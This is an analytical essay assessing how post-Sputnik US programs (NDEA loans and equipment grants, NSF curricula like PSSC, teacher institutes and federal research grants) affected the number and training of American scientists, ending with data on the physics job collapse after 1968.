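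### How many scientists the loans could have added

The American effect per person should be smaller than the Italian one, because a loan only lowered a cost, while the Italian reform removed a legal ban. The ceilings could have supported 300,000 borrowers in four years. If one in five would not otherwise have finished college, the loans produced roughly 60,000 extra graduates. If these graduates chose subjects as other students did, about 19,000 of them took degrees in science or engineering, or nearly 5,000 a year. American colleges awarded about 121,000 such degrees in 1960, so the gain would be 4 percent. It would be 10 percent if half of the borrowers would not otherwise have finished, which seems a generous assumption.

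Both figures include the social sciences. The number of degrees in engineering and the physical sciences barely changed between 1960 and 1967, so any students the loans added in those fields only made up for others who went elsewhere.

The loans probably increased college attendance overall, since they went to students with demonstrated financial need and colleges ran out of loan money before they ran out of applicants. But the loans were hardly directed toward particular fields, so a government that wanted more physicists would have had to lend to a great many future teachers, lawyers and managers for each additional physicist.

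## School science: equipment, testing, new courses and teacher institutes

Besides lending money to college students, the government tried to improve schooling before college. Under the NDEA, it helped schools buy laboratory equipment and paid for aptitude tests and counselors to find able pupils. Through the NSF, it paid scientists to write new courses and teachers to spend their summers studying science. Researchers later measured how much pupils learned from some of these programs, but they hardly ever followed the pupils into careers.

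### Laboratory equipment

Title III allowed up to $70 million a year for equipment. After loans to private schools and a small share for the territories, about $60 million was left for the states to match. If every state had used its full share, public schools would have had $120 million a year to spend, half of it federal. That is roughly $3 a pupil, based on the around 40 million pupils schools had a decade later. Schools could not spend the money on textbooks.

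Each state's share depended on its number of school-age children multiplied by an "allotment ratio", which U.S. Congress defined as

allotment ratio = 100 − 50 × (state income per child ÷ national income per child)

with a minimum of 33⅓ and a maximum of 66⅔. A state with average income had a ratio of 50. A state with half the average income would have had 75, but the maximum reduced that to 66⅔. The poorest states could therefore get at most twice as much per child as the richest. And because of the matching rule, a state that couldn't find its half lost some of the help that the formula offered it.

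The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, judged in *Elementary and Secondary Education for Science and Engineering* (1988) that the Act had succeeded in supplying schools with science equipment. It also credited the Act with training science teachers, though the NSF did most of that work.

Shirley Malcom was at a segregated Black school in Birmingham, Alabama, when Sputnik was launched. She told WHYY that after the Act passed, "we had real science being taught". Supplies reached laboratories that had been empty, and she and her classmates built their own rockets. Malcom later earned a doctorate in ecology, and doubts she would have become a scientist without Sputnik and the attention the Act represented.

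If she is right, she would not have chosen her career without the Act's help. But she is one person looking back after a successful career, and nobody interviewed her classmates. Her account of the laboratories is better evidence than her account of her own choices. It also shows that some help reached Black schools, even though the Act's Southern sponsors had left segregation in place.

The equipment needed replacing, and the improvement does not seem to have lasted. In 1987 the American Institute of Physics surveyed about 3,300 high school physics teachers and got replies from 2,485. Neuschatz, who directed the survey, reports in *Reaching the Critical Mass in High School Physics* that 81 percent had trouble getting enough money for equipment and supplies.

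By then Congress had started a similar program, this time out of fear of economic competition. It provided between $42 million and $120 million a year from 1985 to 1988, mostly for teacher training. Title III's ceiling of $75 million, including supervision, would have been worth about $300 million in 1987. Congress again divided the money by formula, but there was so little that half the grants to school districts were under $1,000, and one district was due to receive $25.

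### Testing and counselors

Title V allowed up to $15 million a year for states to test secondary school pupils and have counselors encourage the able ones to finish school and take the courses that colleges required. The federal government paid the whole cost in the first year and half after that.

Testing and counseling could add a scientist only if the test identified a pupil whom teachers had overlooked and the counselor changed that pupil's plans. The family also had to be able to afford college, perhaps with a Title II loan. The student then had to choose science, which the Act did not require counselors to recommend.

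Flattau and colleagues, who reviewed Title V in 2005, credited it only with contributing to upward trends. A better test would have compared pupils just above and just below whatever score led a counselor to take an interest, but the 1958 law didn't require states to do this.

Evidence from the early 1980s suggests that schools were still failing to reach many able pupils. Neuschatz used a large Department of Education survey, *High School and Beyond*, to see which pupils with above-average mathematics scores took physics.

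| Pupils with above-average mathematics scores | Share who took physics |
|---|---|
| College-preparatory track | 44% |
| General track | 17% |
| Vocational track | 11% |

College-track pupils with below-average scores were more likely to take physics than vocational pupils with above-average scores. Boys with above-average scores took physics at about twice the rate of girls with above-average scores. The survey found little or no difference between these groups in their interest in mathematics.

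This was more than twenty years after Title V began, so it can't show what the program did in 1960. But schools already had the test scores, and the scores alone evidently did not get able pupils into physics classes, because other things mattered more. Testing may also come too early. The Office of Technology Assessment found that pupils' intentions kept changing until well past high school, and that many future scientists chose science only in their first two years of college.

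### Scientists write a physics course

In the mid-1950s, most American pupils who took physics learned it from a single textbook, *Modern Physics*, the best seller since the 1930s. Its 1955 edition illustrated modern physics with transparent overlays of a steam shovel in a construction pit. Physicists at leading universities thought the usual course taught facts about machines and hardly any physics.

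The Physical Science Study Committee (PSSC) set out to replace the existing high school physics course. Jerrold Zacharias, a physicist at MIT, started the committee in 1956, before Sputnik, with NSF money. Its members wrote a textbook, designed laboratory experiments, made films and published a set of short paperbacks called the Science Study Series. Uri Haber-Schaim, who worked on most of the project, recalls in *PSSC Physics* that his summer job there turned into decades of work.

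The course covered fewer topics than *Modern Physics* and spent more time on how physicists reach their conclusions. For example, pupils recorded and described motion themselves before learning the laws of motion. This required apparatus, which schools could buy with Title III money, and a teacher who understood the physics.

The NSF paid for similar projects in other subjects. In the 1960s and 1970s it spent about $200 million on more than fifty of them, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The Biological Sciences Curriculum Study (BSCS) eventually reached about half of American biology classes. The School Mathematics Study Group wrote the best-known version of the "new math", which introduced children to ideas such as sets and number systems. Its members hoped commercial publishers would copy their work.

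By 1968–69, nearly 4 million pupils, about a tenth of the total, were using NSF-funded materials. In a 1977 survey, about half of science classes in grades 6 to 12 used them, but only about a tenth of mathematics classes did. If 4 million pupils a year had used the materials for ten years, the development cost would have been about $5 per pupil per year. On that assumption, developing new courses was cheap compared with sending teachers back to college.

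### How much more pupils learned

The best evidence that the courses worked is a meta-analysis, *The effects of new science curricula on student performance* (Shymansky, Kyle and Alport, 1983). It combined the results of 105 experimental studies of 27 new courses, involving more than 45,000 pupils. Each study compared pupils in a new course with pupils in a traditional one.

The studies used different tests, so the researchers converted each result to an effect size:

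effect size = (average score in new course − average score in traditional course) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out pupils' scores are. On a test with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, about two-thirds of pupils score between 40 and 60. An effect size of 0.25 would mean that the new course raised the average from 50 to 52.5.

*A reassessment of the effects of inquiry‐based science curricula of the 60's* (Shymansky, Hedges and Woodworth, 1990) reanalyzed the evidence using statistical methods that Larry Hedges had developed since the first analysis. Small studies tend to exaggerate effect sizes, and his methods correct for this and give more weight to precise results. The estimated effect of the curricula was smaller than in the first analysis.

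| | 1983 analysis | 1990 reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect size | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Pupils in traditional courses whom the average new-course pupil outscored | 63% | about 60% |
| Groups of outcomes with a significant gain | 7 | 4 |
| Effect on reading, mathematics and other related skills | +0.25 | −0.10 |

The 60 percent comes from converting the 0.25, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. In the reassessment, the gains that held up were in achievement, problem solving, attitudes to science and "process skills", such as measuring and interpreting data.

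An effect of 0.25 is respectable for a change of course materials, but it may still be somewhat too high. The schools and teachers that tried new courses first were probably keener than average, and their pupils might have done well with the old textbook too. The result also depends heavily on the choice of test. PSSC pupils should do better than others on questions about waves if their course spent longer on them, and worse on questions about machinery. Averaging over many studies does not remove either problem if most of the studies share it.

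Still, the new courses probably helped pupils, since the gains covered several kinds of outcome and held up under a stricter analysis. The Office of Technology Assessment also reported smaller differences between boys and girls in the new courses. Pupils did better still when their teachers had attended an institute that prepared them to teach the course.

### Whether more pupils took physics

If better courses attracted pupils to science, the share taking physics should have risen after PSSC arrived. *Physics in the public high schools* (Kelly, 1955) gives figures from before then. In 1952 about 21 percent of high school graduates had studied physics, though only 4.3 percent of all pupils were taking it at any one time, mostly because it came in the final year. In 1895 more than 95 percent of graduates had studied it, but few teenagers finished high school then, and by 1952 the schools had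 taken in many pupils with no plans for college.

In 1987, after thirty years of PSSC and its successors, about one pupil in five took physics. Neuschatz found that the figure had been roughly stable since 1948.

The long decline in the share of pupils taking physics had ended before PSSC materials reached schools, so something other than the new courses had stopped it. The number taking physics did grow, but that was because there were more pupils, and it would have grown with the old textbook as well.

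Neuschatz blamed the flat share of pupils taking physics on two old habits of American schools. States usually required only one or two years of science for graduation, and schools taught physics last, after biology and chemistry. A pupil could finish the required science before reaching physics, which had a reputation for being hard, and mostly those who needed it for college went on to take it. Lack of access was not the main reason, at least by 1987, when 96 percent of pupils attended a school that offered physics every year or every other year.

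Low enrollment also made good teaching harder. Three-quarters of schools had only one or two physics classes, too few to occupy a full-time physics teacher. Only 28 percent of physics teachers taught more physics than all other subjects combined, and Neuschatz classed 31 percent as "draftees" from other subjects. One teacher surveyed had never taken a physics course and wrote that the superintendent had known they weren't certified to teach it. PSSC was a demanding course for teachers with so little background in physics.

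The share did rise later. AIP's *High School Physics Enrollments and Class Availability* (2026), based on the same institute's surveys, shows it growing steadily from 1987 until 2008–09, then levelling off. About 1.5 million pupils took physics in 2023–24, slightly fewer than five years earlier.

Both habits that Neuschatz described had changed by then. Nearly all the states that set graduation requirements had been raising them for mathematics and science since 1980, and AIP now believes that most pupils take physics before their final year. Other things may have helped, including the growing number of pupils who planned to go to college. But enrollment grew when schools changed the rules about what pupils had to take and when, after failing to grow when physicists improved the course.

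### Summer institutes for teachers

The NSF spent more on teachers than on courses. Between 1954 and 1974 it paid over $500 million for teacher institutes, or more than $2 billion in 1987 dollars. Most ran full-time over the summer at a university, which paid teachers a stipend and their travel costs. Others met after school or lasted a whole academic year.

In the early 1960s the NSF supported about 1,000 institutes a year, each lasting four to twelve weeks. They reached just over 40,000 teachers a year, about 15 percent of high school mathematics and science teachers. Even if attendance had been that high in all twenty years, the institutes would have provided only 800,000 places, so each place cost at least $625. The cost per place was probably nearer $1,250, if average attendance was half the peak.

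By 1977, 47 percent of science teachers and 37 percent of mathematics teachers in grades 10 to 12 had attended an institute, but only about 5 percent of teachers of the youngest children had. When the NSF reorganized the program in 1970, it concluded that no voluntary program was likely to reach many more teachers.

The institutes taught subject knowledge, mostly through lectures, on the theory that teachers who knew more science would teach it better. Congress's auditing agency, the GAO, reviewed existing studies in *New Directions for Federal Programs To Aid Mathematics and Science Teaching* (1984). It found "no evidence" that improving teachers' knowledge would raise their pupils' achievement, according to Walton's *G.A.O. Questions Science-Teacher Plans* (1984). Only one study had linked attendance at an institute to better results for pupils.

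They also found that the teachers who enrolled were already better prepared than those who never applied. This selection effect makes the lack of a clear benefit more striking, because the pupils of better-prepared teachers should have scored higher even if the institutes had taught those teachers nothing.

One study did find a difference, and it may be the one the auditors counted. *The Effect of Teacher Participation in NSF Institutes Upon Student Achievement* (1974) tested the classes of a random sample of science teachers. The classes of teachers who had attended an institute did significantly better in senior high schools, but not in junior high schools. The researchers repeated the study with mathematics teachers and found the same pattern.

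The sample was random, but attendance at the institutes wasn't, because teachers chose whether to apply. The researchers also adjusted for teachers' own test scores, so they were comparing teachers who knew about the same amount. That is an odd way to test institutes meant to add to teachers' knowledge. The remaining difference must have come from something else, such as new ways of running a laboratory or the enthusiasm that led some teachers to apply.

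NSF staff rejected the auditors' conclusion, citing a 1983 meta-analysis of 65 studies in which pupils did better when their teachers had more training, especially in science. Robert York, who managed the review, said his team had considered the meta-analysis and stood by its conclusion. The auditors had said only that the link was unproven.

The Office of Technology Assessment judged the institutes more favorably. It surveyed researchers in science teaching, who recalled that teachers came back with up-to-date knowledge, experience of doing experiments and colleagues they kept in touch with for years. Some of the teachers became leaders in science education. The office also doubted that pupils' test scores were a fair measure of a program meant to bring teachers up to date.

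Those benefits may be real, but the people who described them mostly belonged to the profession the institutes had served. The same survey produced some complaints. Many institutes gave credit toward a graduate degree in education, and good teachers used the degree to move into administration or leave schools altogether. Some of them were physics teachers whose training the government had paid for.

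The auditors had a better opinion of programs that retrained teachers of other subjects to teach mathematics and science. They found 17 of them. Those run by states and school districts kept more of their trainees than those run by universities, perhaps because they screened candidates more carefully and charged them little or nothing. It was too early to know how well the retrained teachers taught or how long they would stay. Retraining added new mathematics and science teachers, whereas the institutes mostly improved the skills of existing ones.

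York's team also questioned whether there was a serious shortage of science teachers. The evidence came mainly from opinion surveys, which the team called "very weak".

### Why the new courses faded

The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that by 1988 science courses had slipped back into stressing facts over reasoning. The projects had several weaknesses from the start. Research scientists ran them, and many teachers felt that nobody had asked them how the materials worked in class. The high school courses suited pupils who planned to study science at college but frustrated many others. Schools often adopted a course without giving teachers enough money or support to learn it.

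Lack of teacher training did the most damage in elementary schools. Three NSF science courses for young children never became well established, largely because teachers were not prepared to teach them. The agency's analysts thought this ironic, because Shirley Malcom, by then at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, had told them that the courses seemed especially successful with minority and disadvantaged children.

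The psychologist Jerome Bruner led the design of "Man: A Course of Study," a fifth-grade social studies course that became a political scandal. Children compared human beings with other animals and studied the Netsilik, an Inuit people in northern Canada, through films and stories. Some of the stories dealt with killing infants and abandoning the old in times of hunger. Critics thought these stories were unfit for children and complained that the course taught students to see all values as relative. In 1975 John Conlan, a Republican congressman from Arizona, led an attack on the course in Congress.

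The NSF had tried to avoid this kind of trouble. To keep the federal government from controlling what schools taught, it did not review finished courses, and it let the developers own and distribute them. As a result, the NSF had paid for a course it had not checked and couldn't easily defend. It became extremely cautious about new courses for years afterward.

Public attitudes had also changed. In 1958 it was hard to oppose anything that scientists said would help beat the Soviet Union. By the 1970s, according to WHYY, many people distrusted science and experts and thought new ways of teaching undermined traditional and religious values. John Rudolph, a historian of science education, told WHYY that it is harder to raise money for teaching people to understand ideas than for training people the country is said to need. The new courses had been promoted as a way to train such people, though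 much of what they did well was help students understand ideas.

In 1981–82 the Reagan administration closed the NSF's education division, but science teachers and researchers persuaded it to revive the division in 1983. The NSF courses continued to have influence through commercial textbooks, which had copied some of their methods, especially hands-on experiments. A quarter of the students who earned physics degrees in 1983–84 had taken one of the courses in high school, which would have been around 1980, some twenty years after the course came out. (The Office of Technology Assessment calls the course "BSCS physics", almost certainly an error for PSSC, since BSCS taught biology.)

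### Better lessons and more scientists

A quarter of physics graduates had taken PSSC, but this doesn't show that the course led them to study physics. Schools with strong science departments were more likely to adopt PSSC, and their pupils were more likely to study physics anyway. A fair comparison would track what pupils of similar ability in similar schools, some with PSSC and some without, studied at college.

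A small gain in average preparation can greatly increase the number of people above a high threshold. Suppose that preparation were all that mattered, and that only the best-prepared 2 percent of young people could complete a physics degree. If everyone's preparation improved by 0.25 standard deviations, as in the 1990 reassessment, that share would rise to about 3.6 percent, and the number of possible physicists would rise by nearly 80 percent.

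The number of degrees in engineering and the physical sciences hardly changed between 1960 and 1967, despite the new courses. This is only a rough test, because the courses spread slowly and most 1967 graduates had probably never used them. But it suggests that poor preparation was not the main thing keeping young people out of science. Jobs, pay and interest in other subjects probably mattered more, and better textbooks could do little to change those.

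Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, wrote in 1963 that improving scientific manpower was "primarily a matter of quality not quantity". He wanted to give more opportunities to students who had already chosen science, not to divert others into it. The new courses fit that aim fairly well because they worked best for pupils already heading for science.

A pupil who took PSSC physics in 1962 and continued at the usual pace would have earned a doctorate around 1974, when the United States had more new physicists than jobs for them.

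## Research money, university departments and supervisors

Graduate students in physics learned to do research by working for a professor, who usually needed federal money to take them on. Fellowships from the NSF and the NDEA supported only a minority. Many others worked as research assistants on grants and contracts that agencies had awarded for research.

### How a grant trains people

The GAO distinguishes between direct and indirect funding for graduate students. Direct funding reaches the student through a fellowship or traineeship. Indirect funding is pay that comes out of a larger award to a university, and the professor who holds the award usually chooses the student.

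A research grant pays the student a wage for work that often becomes the student's dissertation, and buys the equipment the student learns to use. The university also receives payments for indirect costs such as buildings and administration, and in early 2025 the Trump administration was seeking to cap these payments for biomedical research, according to the Harvard Gazette's *U.S. innovation ecosystem is envy of world. Here's how it got started* (2025). Professors also use grants to hire some new PhDs to work in their laboratories.

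The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons program, steered the students it supported into its own work more clearly than most training programs have. *Cold War Classroom* (2020), a set of lecture slides by Kaiser, reports that 75 percent of the physicists who finished doctorates with the Commission's support in 1953 took jobs with the Commission. Only about a quarter of the Defense Department's fellows of 2000–2009 had worked for the department or on its contracts and grants. Some of the Commission's students would have gone into nuclear work anyway.

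The Commission also created jobs to suit the number of physicists. According to a July 1951 memo, it should build one accelerator for every five nuclear physicists who wanted to use one, because five made an effective team. Three years earlier, its scientific advisers had said that physics needed only one accelerator of a powerful new type, but the Commission built two to protect physicists' morale.

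This way of training people depends on funding that can stop. The Association of American Universities, which lobbies for research universities, says a university needs to know it can support a new doctoral student for five or six years. The AAU blames uncertainty about federal funding for a recent 15 percent fall in doctoral admissions at major research universities. It has an interest in blaming funding, but the explanation is plausible, because a department that admits a student today is relying on grants its professors have not yet won.

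### Where the money came from

In the United States, funding for basic research in physics grew 25-fold in about fifteen years, starting just before the Second World War, according to a 1987 article by the historian Paul Forman that Kaiser uses in his lecture. Forman also found that military agencies, including the formally civilian Atomic Energy Commission, supplied 96 percent of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954. The military share rose even though the NSF began making grants between those years.

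Some officials valued the training as much as the research. In 1950 Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist who served on the Atomic Energy Commission, described scientific manpower as a "war commodity" that the country should stockpile and ration. Even if a university physicist's experiment had no military use, the grant for it paid to train people who could work on weapons later.

Forman thought the money had corrupted the field. Physicists, he wrote, claimed "a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had". Kaiser finds this too simple, because it doesn't explain how a budget changes what people think about. He looks instead at ordinary features of university life, such as class sizes and which topics made convenient dissertations.

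### How many doctorates grants produce

*Federal Research Funding and STEM Education* (Cook, Ghose and Khmelnitskaya, 2026) gives the most thorough estimate of what research grants add to training. It matches federal research funding to the degrees awarded at 200 American research universities between 1971 and 2016, and attributes 27.4 percent of the doctorates and 14.7 percent of the bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics to federal grants.

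They used a triple-difference design, which makes three comparisons at once. In an invented example, University A receives a large increase in research money and University B does not.

| | Doctorates before | Doctorates after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| University A, science | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| University A, other fields | 20 | 25 | +5 |
| University B, science | 40 | 48 | +8 |
| University B, other fields | 20 | 24 | +4 |

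Science at A grew by 20 doctorates, but other fields there grew by 5, so the researcher subtracts 5 to account for A's general growth and gets 15. At B, which received no new money, science still grew by 4 more than other fields. Subtracting that 4 leaves 11 doctorates as the estimated effect of the grants.

This removes the effects of anything that changes a whole university, such as a popular new president, or science everywhere, such as a satellite launch. It doesn't remove the effects of changes that are specific to science at one university and happen when the money arrives. Suppose university A decides to build a leading engineering school and hires twenty ambitious professors. They will win grants and attract students, and the estimated effect of the grants will include all of those students.

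The comparison with other fields can also mislead. If university A spends some of its new income on the history department, history grows too and the estimate is too low. If history students switch to engineering, the estimate is too high, because it counts both engineering's gain and history's loss. Cook and colleagues reduced this risk by using several non-science fields for comparison. The *Reproducibility package for Federal Research Funding And STEM Education* (2026) records that a World Bank team successfully reran the calculations, which checks the arithmetic but not the design.

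The effect on undergraduates is more surprising than the effect on doctoral students, because research grants rarely pay undergraduates. Grants seem to work partly by expanding what a university can teach. Cook and colleagues estimate that a year's federal research funding leads universities to open about 161 doctoral programs within seven years, or 6.3 percent of the number on offer. The effects were mostly in biology and engineering, which the biggest funding agencies favored. So grants both expanded training and pulled students toward whatever the agencies wanted to study.

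A second estimate supports this. *Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used differences in support between agencies and over time, and found that when the government paid for more doctoral trainees, the number of new PhDs rose roughly one for one.

This can be true even though the evidence on NSF fellows shows that most would have found other support. When a student in a well-funded laboratory wins a fellowship, the professor no longer has to pay that student from a grant and can hire someone else. The fellowship then adds a scientist other than the winner. Studies that compare winners with applicants who narrowly missed out can't detect this, so they may understate what fellowships add, at least where professors have grant money to spare and more good applicants than places.

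### The price of an extra astronomer

Metcalfe (2007), in *The Production Rate and Employment of Ph.D. Astronomers*, compared federal funding for astronomy since 1970 with the number of astronomy dissertations at American universities four years later. He found that an extra $100 million a year, in 2000 dollars, was associated with 40 to 50 more new PhDs a year.

Metcalfe calls this a correlation, and there are good reasons not to infer causation from it. He tried every delay from zero to five years, and all fitted the data equally well. If grants were producing astronomers by paying for their training, a delay of several years should fit much better than none, because almost nobody completes a doctorate in the year the money arrives.

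The relation also depends heavily on one decade. The table takes four years from Metcalfe's data and adjusts the funding for consumer prices.

| Year of funding | Federal astronomy funding, 2000 dollars | Dissertations four years later |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | $560 million | 186 |
| 1979 | $675 million | 129 |
| 1982 | $490 million | 132 |
| 1992 | $905 million | 303 |

Between 1982 and 1992, while NASA was preparing the Hubble Space Telescope, astronomy funding rose by about $415 million and dissertations rose by 171, or 41 for each $100 million. But between 1972 and 1979, funding rose by a fifth and dissertations fell by almost a third. Students were avoiding graduate school in many fields in the late 1970s, and the extra money did not bring them back to astronomy.

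Some of the extra astronomers would probably have become scientists in other fields even without the money. Astronomy departments awarded only about a quarter of the additional degrees between the mid-1980s and mid-1990s, and physics departments also train many astrophysicists. A physics student who wrote about galaxies because there was money for it might otherwise have written about semiconductors.

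If the correlation were entirely causal, each extra astronomer would have cost between $2 million and $2.5 million. A Title IV fellow cost at most $14,100 over three years, or about $83,000 in 2000 dollars. Even if only one fellow in ten trained because of the fellowship, each of those extra trainees would have cost around $830,000. Research money is therefore an expensive way to train people if training is all the government wants. But most of the Hubble-era money paid for telescopes and discoveries, and a government that wants those as well gets the astronomers at little extra cost.

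### Whether grants worked the same way in the 1960s

Cook and colleagues could not extend their main analysis to the years after Sputnik. For 1963 to 1970 they had only each university's total funding, which they typed in from printed reports.

Universities were expanding quickly in the 1960s, so a grant may have added more students than it did in the 1980s, when many departments were not growing. But good students in the 1960s had more fellowships to choose from, so a grant may often have paid for someone who already had support. The mix of fields was different too. Military agencies and the Atomic Energy Commission paid for physics and electronics, while the later effects were strongest in biology, which health agencies fund.

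*Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to testing the system of the 1960s, because it examines what happened when part of that system shut down. Defense Department funding for universities fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s, and the number of university scientists, the production of PhDs and research output declined afterward. Doctorates were also falling in most fields for other reasons, so the result depends on how well the paper separates the effect of the cuts from the general decline. Still, it fits the later estimates.

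If the 27.4 percent also held in 1970, a rough estimate is that grants would have produced about 4,850 of the roughly 17,700 science and engineering doctorates that American universities awarded that year. Federal research money at universities had tripled between fiscal 1959 and 1965, so perhaps two-thirds of the 4,850, or about 3,200, came from the growth in funding after Sputnik. National totals suggest 6,000 to 7,500 extra science and engineering doctorates in 1970, so the growth in grants would account for about half.

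That is probably a little high, because the 17,700 includes most of the social sciences, which received fewer grants. But a full class of Title IV fellows could have added only about 1,050 doctorates in all fields, even if no fellow would have finished without the money. If the later estimates are any guide, research grants added more scientists than the fellowships Congress had created for that purpose.

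### New doctoral departments

Using a database of dissertations, Kaiser counted 52 American universities that awarded doctorates in physics in 1950, 78 in 1960 and 148 in 1970.

The 50 percent rise in the 1950s came almost entirely before the NDEA could have had an effect. The faster growth of the 1960s is what one would expect from Title IV, whose fellowships went only to new or expanded programs. Research grants probably did less to create departments. In the later period they accounted for 27 percent of doctorates but only about 6 percent of doctoral programs, so most of the extra students must have joined existing departments. New departments have trouble winning grants until they have equipment and well-known professors.

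A university department goes on training people after the alarm has passed, whether or not anyone needs them. A professor who supervises one doctorate every two years for thirty years produces fifteen PhDs. One can take over the professor's job, and the other fourteen have to find work elsewhere unless universities keep growing. Metcalfe cites a 1991 model by the astronomer Harley Thronson in which extra research money adds to the surplus of astronomers. Retirements open up jobs for a while, but the newly hired professors then train students and the surplus grows again. In 1995 there were nearly six new astronomers for every tenure-track job advertised in American astronomy's main job listing.

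Professors also controlled who got in, and they mostly chose people like themselves. Women earned about 16 percent of physics bachelor's degrees in the 1930s and 4 percent in the 1950s, while their share of physics doctorates fell from 4 to 2 percent. Veterans studying on the GI Bill explain part of the decline, since nearly all were men. But the head of Berkeley's physics department, then the largest in the country, wrote in 1955 that it had never had a Black graduate student. At Harvard, where three to seven of about 100 physics doctoral students were women, the university kept the women's files in a separate building, and the women sometimes missed notices about examinations.

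The papers Kaiser collected often mention wives and children and include jokes about bathing suits. They show a weakness of leaving training to supervisors. The people who picked the students overlooked much of the population while officials complained of a desperate shortage of physicists. A fellowship agency could at least have set a rule against this, though the NSF's own awards went to very few women in the same decade.

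### Quantum mechanics in a crowded classroom

Kaiser's most original work is about how so many students changed physics. He focused on first-year graduate quantum mechanics because nearly every American physics department came to require it after the war.

Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and smaller particles, predicts the results of experiments extremely well, but it usually gives only the probability of each result. Physicists have argued since the 1920s about what that implies about the world. Before the Second World War, American professors taught these arguments along with the calculations. At the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), doctoral students kept notebooks from 1929 to 1969 recording what examiners had asked them. In the 1930s the examiners asked about the philosophical puzzles. By the early 1950s one student complained that his study of paradoxes "was of no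 use in the exam", and another advised memorizing the standard problems.

Kaiser collected lecture notes from courses in the 1950s and matched them with enrollment records. Courses that still covered interpretation averaged about 13 students and devoted 12.8 percent of their material to it. Courses that concentrated on calculation averaged about 39 students and devoted 2.6 percent to interpretation. A professor can discuss an essay with 13 students, but with 39 it is much easier to set problems that have one right answer.

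In a required course, class size depended mostly on the size of the department, so it is less likely that classes were small because philosophical teaching put students off. Kaiser also tested other explanations for the move away from philosophy. The puzzles had not been solved, and physicists outside the United States were still working on them. Wartime work on radar and the atomic bomb may have made some physicists impatient with philosophy, but a number of professors who had held senior wartime jobs went back to teaching it. The style of a department's course was also unrelated to where its graduates found work, which is evidence against the idea that industrial employers caused the change.

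Graduate physics textbooks included a larger share of problems requiring written explanations after enrollments fell. Kaiser and his assistants went through 33 textbooks that American physicists published between 1949 and 1978, containing 6,261 problems. About a tenth of the problems required a written explanation in books published while enrollments were growing, compared with almost half in books published soon after enrollments collapsed. Stanford used a true-or-false general examination for nearly twenty years, then made essay questions 40 percent of it when student numbers fell.

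The 1970s textbooks are the weakest part of this evidence, because much more than class size changed in American universities around 1970. The comparison with other countries is stronger. Western European universities faced little enrollment pressure after the war, and their textbooks kept long sections on philosophy that American reviewers called "excessive". In Britain and Canada, where enrollments grew much as they did in the United States, the textbooks resembled American ones.

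Crowding also affected which research a department would support. In the mid-1950s Berkeley refused to promote Roland Good, who worked on the foundations of quantum theory. Reports on him described him as a productive researcher and an effective teacher. But his subject was "not the sort of work that can readily be used for Ph.D. theses", and the department had very many students who needed thesis topics.

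### Journals that nobody could read

All those students had to publish something. The *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, printed fewer than 5,000 pages in 1951 and more than 30,000 in 1974. During Samuel Goudsmit's time as editor, its staff grew from two secretaries and an assistant to thirty people. In 1966 he told a colleague that the journal was no longer like a neighborhood grocery store but more like a supermarket, with the manager out of sight on the top floor.

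Readers complained that they had no room for the Physical Review at home. Goudsmit recommended tearing out the useful articles and throwing the rest away, which one correspondent considered barbaric. A Caltech physicist did this with his 1963 issues and cut the shelf space they took up from two feet to a few inches.

The more serious problem was that physicists stopped reading outside their own specialties. In 1930 the subject index of *Physics Abstracts*, which summarized articles from around the world, had eight main headings. By 1965 nuclear physics alone had 35 subdivisions and solid-state physics had 38. Leaders of the American Physical Society refused to divide the *Physical Review* in the 1950s because they feared doing so would divide physics. Ten years later they let members subscribe to half of it, and only 45 percent chose to keep both halves. The journal split into four journals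 in 1970, the year submissions stopped growing.

### Growth against quality

None of this shows that American physicists became worse at physics, because Kaiser counts things such as pages and problems, which don't measure how good a physicist is. American physicists discovered new particles frequently in the early 1950s, and students who practiced calculations for years presumably became very good at them. Specialization is also a normal result of growth in any science.

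He shows, more narrowly, that when a field grows faster than its supply of supervisors, teachers shift toward work they can set and mark in bulk, and departments favor research that divides neatly into dissertations. Problems that are hard to divide, or that require long conversation with an experienced person, get less attention even if everyone agrees they matter. The foundations of quantum mechanics were one such problem. Physicists had not settled them, but for about twenty years most American students had little reason to think about them.

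Spreading the students over 148 departments must have relieved some of the crowding, but many of the new departments were small and had few experienced supervisors. Most of Kaiser's classroom evidence comes from famous departments such as Berkeley, Stanford and Caltech, so it is much harder to know how well the new ones trained students. A program that grows quickly has to crowd its best supervisors, rely on new ones, or do both, as American physics did.

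### Research spending and invention

Research money was also supposed to produce inventions and jobs, and economists have measured these effects better than they have measured training. During the Second World War, the government spent the equivalent of $7.4 billion in 2020 money on more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities, according to Axios' *The long-term gains of Big Science* (2020). Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat compared places and technologies that received more of this money with those that received less. In a later version of the study, *America, Jump-Started* (2023), they concluded that the contracts created clusters of invention around the country, with more high-technology companies and jobs, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

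In *Moonshot* (2025), Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley used the space race with the Soviet Union to identify research spending that local economic conditions had not caused. Manufacturing output and employment grew in the industries and places where NASA's contractors did their research. But the gains were about the same size as those from a similar amount of other government spending.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different outcomes. Gross and Sampat measured mainly patents, which research should produce, while Kantor and Whalley measured manufacturing output and employment, which almost any large contract can raise. Neither study measured how many scientists the money trained. Some of the inventors in the wartime clusters may have learned their skills while working on the contracts, while others already had doctorates and moved to where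 the work was.

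## The collapse of jobs after 1968 and the failure of forecasts

At the 1967 joint annual meeting of the American Physical Society and the physics teachers' association, 895 job seekers signed the placement register and employers listed 617 openings. A year later there were 984 job seekers and 254 openings. *Supply and Demand for Physicists* (Strassenburg, 1970) gives the figures up to 1970, and Kaiser found those for a 1971 meeting in an archive.

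| Year | Job seekers | Openings | Job seekers per opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 677 | 369 | 1.8 |
| 1967 | 895 | 617 | 1.5 |
| 1968 | 984 | 254 | 3.9 |
| 1969 | 1,285 | 234 | 5.5 |
| 1970 | 1,347 | 121 | 11.1 |
| 1971 | 1,053 | 53 | 19.9 |

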